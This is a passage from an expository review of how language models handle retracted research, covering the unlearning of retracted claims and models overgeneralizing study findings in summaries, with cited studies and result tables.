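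*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025, giving each five tasks about each of 15 retracted articles. The tasks included an overview of the topic, a summary of the article, and questions about whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight articles. Three tools made for research did not complete all five correctly for any article. Several of the tools search the web or a database of papers, so not all the failures come from training.

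The problem remained in October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study retracted by its journal in 2017, and didn't mention the retraction.

### Why models miss retractions

The simplest explanation is that the model never read about the retraction. That is plausible for ordinary papers, given how many retractions peS2o doesn't mention. It is less convincing for the articles in Thelwall's test, since the web contains plenty of text about them.

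A model may also have been trained on reports of a retraction without connecting them to the retracted article. A news story, for example, might mention "a superconductivity paper in *Nature*" without giving its title. Some of the models trained on invented biographies similarly failed to connect a stored employer with the person's name. A weak connection of this kind could explain Gemma's vague, partly wrong account of the superconductivity case.

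Or the model may have stored the retraction but not used it. Thelwall's prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that this text showed no sign of a retraction. That is a reasonable reply to the literal instruction, so the test may understate what the models had learned. But the instruction can't easily explain the cheetah answers, because the prompt for those contained only the claim.

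Models do respond to a retraction notice in the prompt. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text got eight of nine answers about them right. GPT-4o mini was also accidentally given retraction notices in place of two articles' abstracts. It gave those articles average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, while most articles scored above 3.

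Gracia found the same thing with corrections to European Union laws. Gracia gave five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side. The models picked the corrected version 53 percent of the time without labels and 93 percent when each version had its date and a label marking whether it was a correction. But models can use a label in the prompt much more easily than one in the training text, as the experiment with disclaimers on false documents showed.

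Researchers could separate the three explanations using a model with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3. For each retracted paper, they would count the documents that repeat its claim, the documents that report the retraction, and how many of the latter give the paper's title. Then they would question the model in several ways about the retracted papers and about similar papers in good standing.

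| Explanation | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| The model never read about the retraction | It misses the retractions that the corpus doesn't mention and recognises most of the others |
| It read about the retraction but didn't link it to the article | It can describe the affair or continue the notice but fails when given the title, and does better when one document contains both |
| It stored the retraction but didn't use it | It recognises many more retractions when the prompt asks what it remembers, not what the abstract shows |

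More than one explanation could be right, and counts alone wouldn't show which ones are, for the same reasons as in the frequency studies. A better experiment would add retraction notices for a random half of the papers during further training. It should also test whether the model believes the papers' claims, because a model could learn that a journal had retracted a paper and still believe what the paper claimed.

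### Removing a claim after training

Developers can try to remove a claim that a model has already learned, which researchers call unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The retracted set contained 141 claims from 91 papers in Dolma. The researchers wrote up to eight questions about each claim, kept those that Olmo 3 7B could answer consistently, and split them into two groups. They used one group to remove the claims and the other to check whether the model had forgotten the claims or only the questions used to remove them.

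One method, called gradient difference, changes the weights like this:

new weights = old weights − η · a · ∇loss(keep) + η · b · ∇loss(forget)

Here ∇loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the step size, and a and b weight the two terms. Subtracting the first term makes the model better at questions it should still answer, and adding the second makes it worse at the targeted ones. The other method in the table, negative preference optimisation, trains the model to give the old answers less probability than it originally did. The researchers combined it with training on other questions to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

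The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers about the retracted papers. MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, shows whether the model lost other abilities.

| Model | Questions used for removal | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| After gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| After preference method | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
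| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| After gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| After preference method | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference roughly halved Olmo's score on the questions used for removal but barely changed its score on the others, so the model mostly kept the claims. The preference method made Llama forget both sets, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points.

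When the researchers swapped the two sets for Olmo, gradient difference had more effect on the questions not used in training and cut exact answers from 87.9 to 54.9 percent. But a more lenient score that credits similar wording fell only from 94.7 to 82.5. Exact answers about other papers also fell, from 87.3 to 68.3 percent, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage.

Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models had a similar problem, since they gave the true capitals but still did badly in the guessing game.

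Even perfect removal would not give the model the right belief. In examples from the computer science set, the models answered "false" to true statements after unlearning. For a paper withdrawn over plagiarism, that could replace a correct belief with an error without teaching the model that the paper was retracted.

Retracted papers may be easier to deal with before training. Gracia suggests attaching retraction data to each paper, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, already provides this data. Developers could then drop retracted papers or label them as retracted. But dropping a paper would still leave other papers that cite it and repeat its claim, and nobody has tested whether the labels would work in pretraining.

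### Summaries that drop the limits

A paper can also be sound and still mislead once its conditions disappear. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. They counted three ways of broadening a conclusion:

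- dropping the group or quantity it applied to, as when "patients in the trial" becomes "patients"
- changing the past tense to the present, which turns one study's result into a general fact
- turning a finding into a recommendation

According to one original abstract, young people with type 2 diabetes who took either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

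Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the summaries had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most models overstate findings more, and nobody knows why. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how much they overstated. Overstatement fell considerably when the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, was set to zero.

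Peters and Chin-Yee then compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by medical experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would then be about 1.21, which is a probability of about 55 percent, less than three times the experts'.

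A broader conclusion is not always wrong. A change of tense may be harmless, and other studies may support a general claim. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the summary went beyond the text it summarised. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

This finding is about the model's output, and training data may not be the cause. The model left out limits that were stated in the text it was given. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during post-training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that post-training could also make models overrate scientific claims by teaching them to trust scientific sources. Neither study tested these explanations.

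Training text could still contribute, because scientists often overstate their own results. Abstracts also leave out some limitations. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A model trained on such text might learn that scientific summaries usually omit caveats.

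Comparing how base models and the assistants built from them summarize the same abstracts would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. These effects could become harder to separate over time, because when people publish online summaries that omit a study's limits, later models may train on them.
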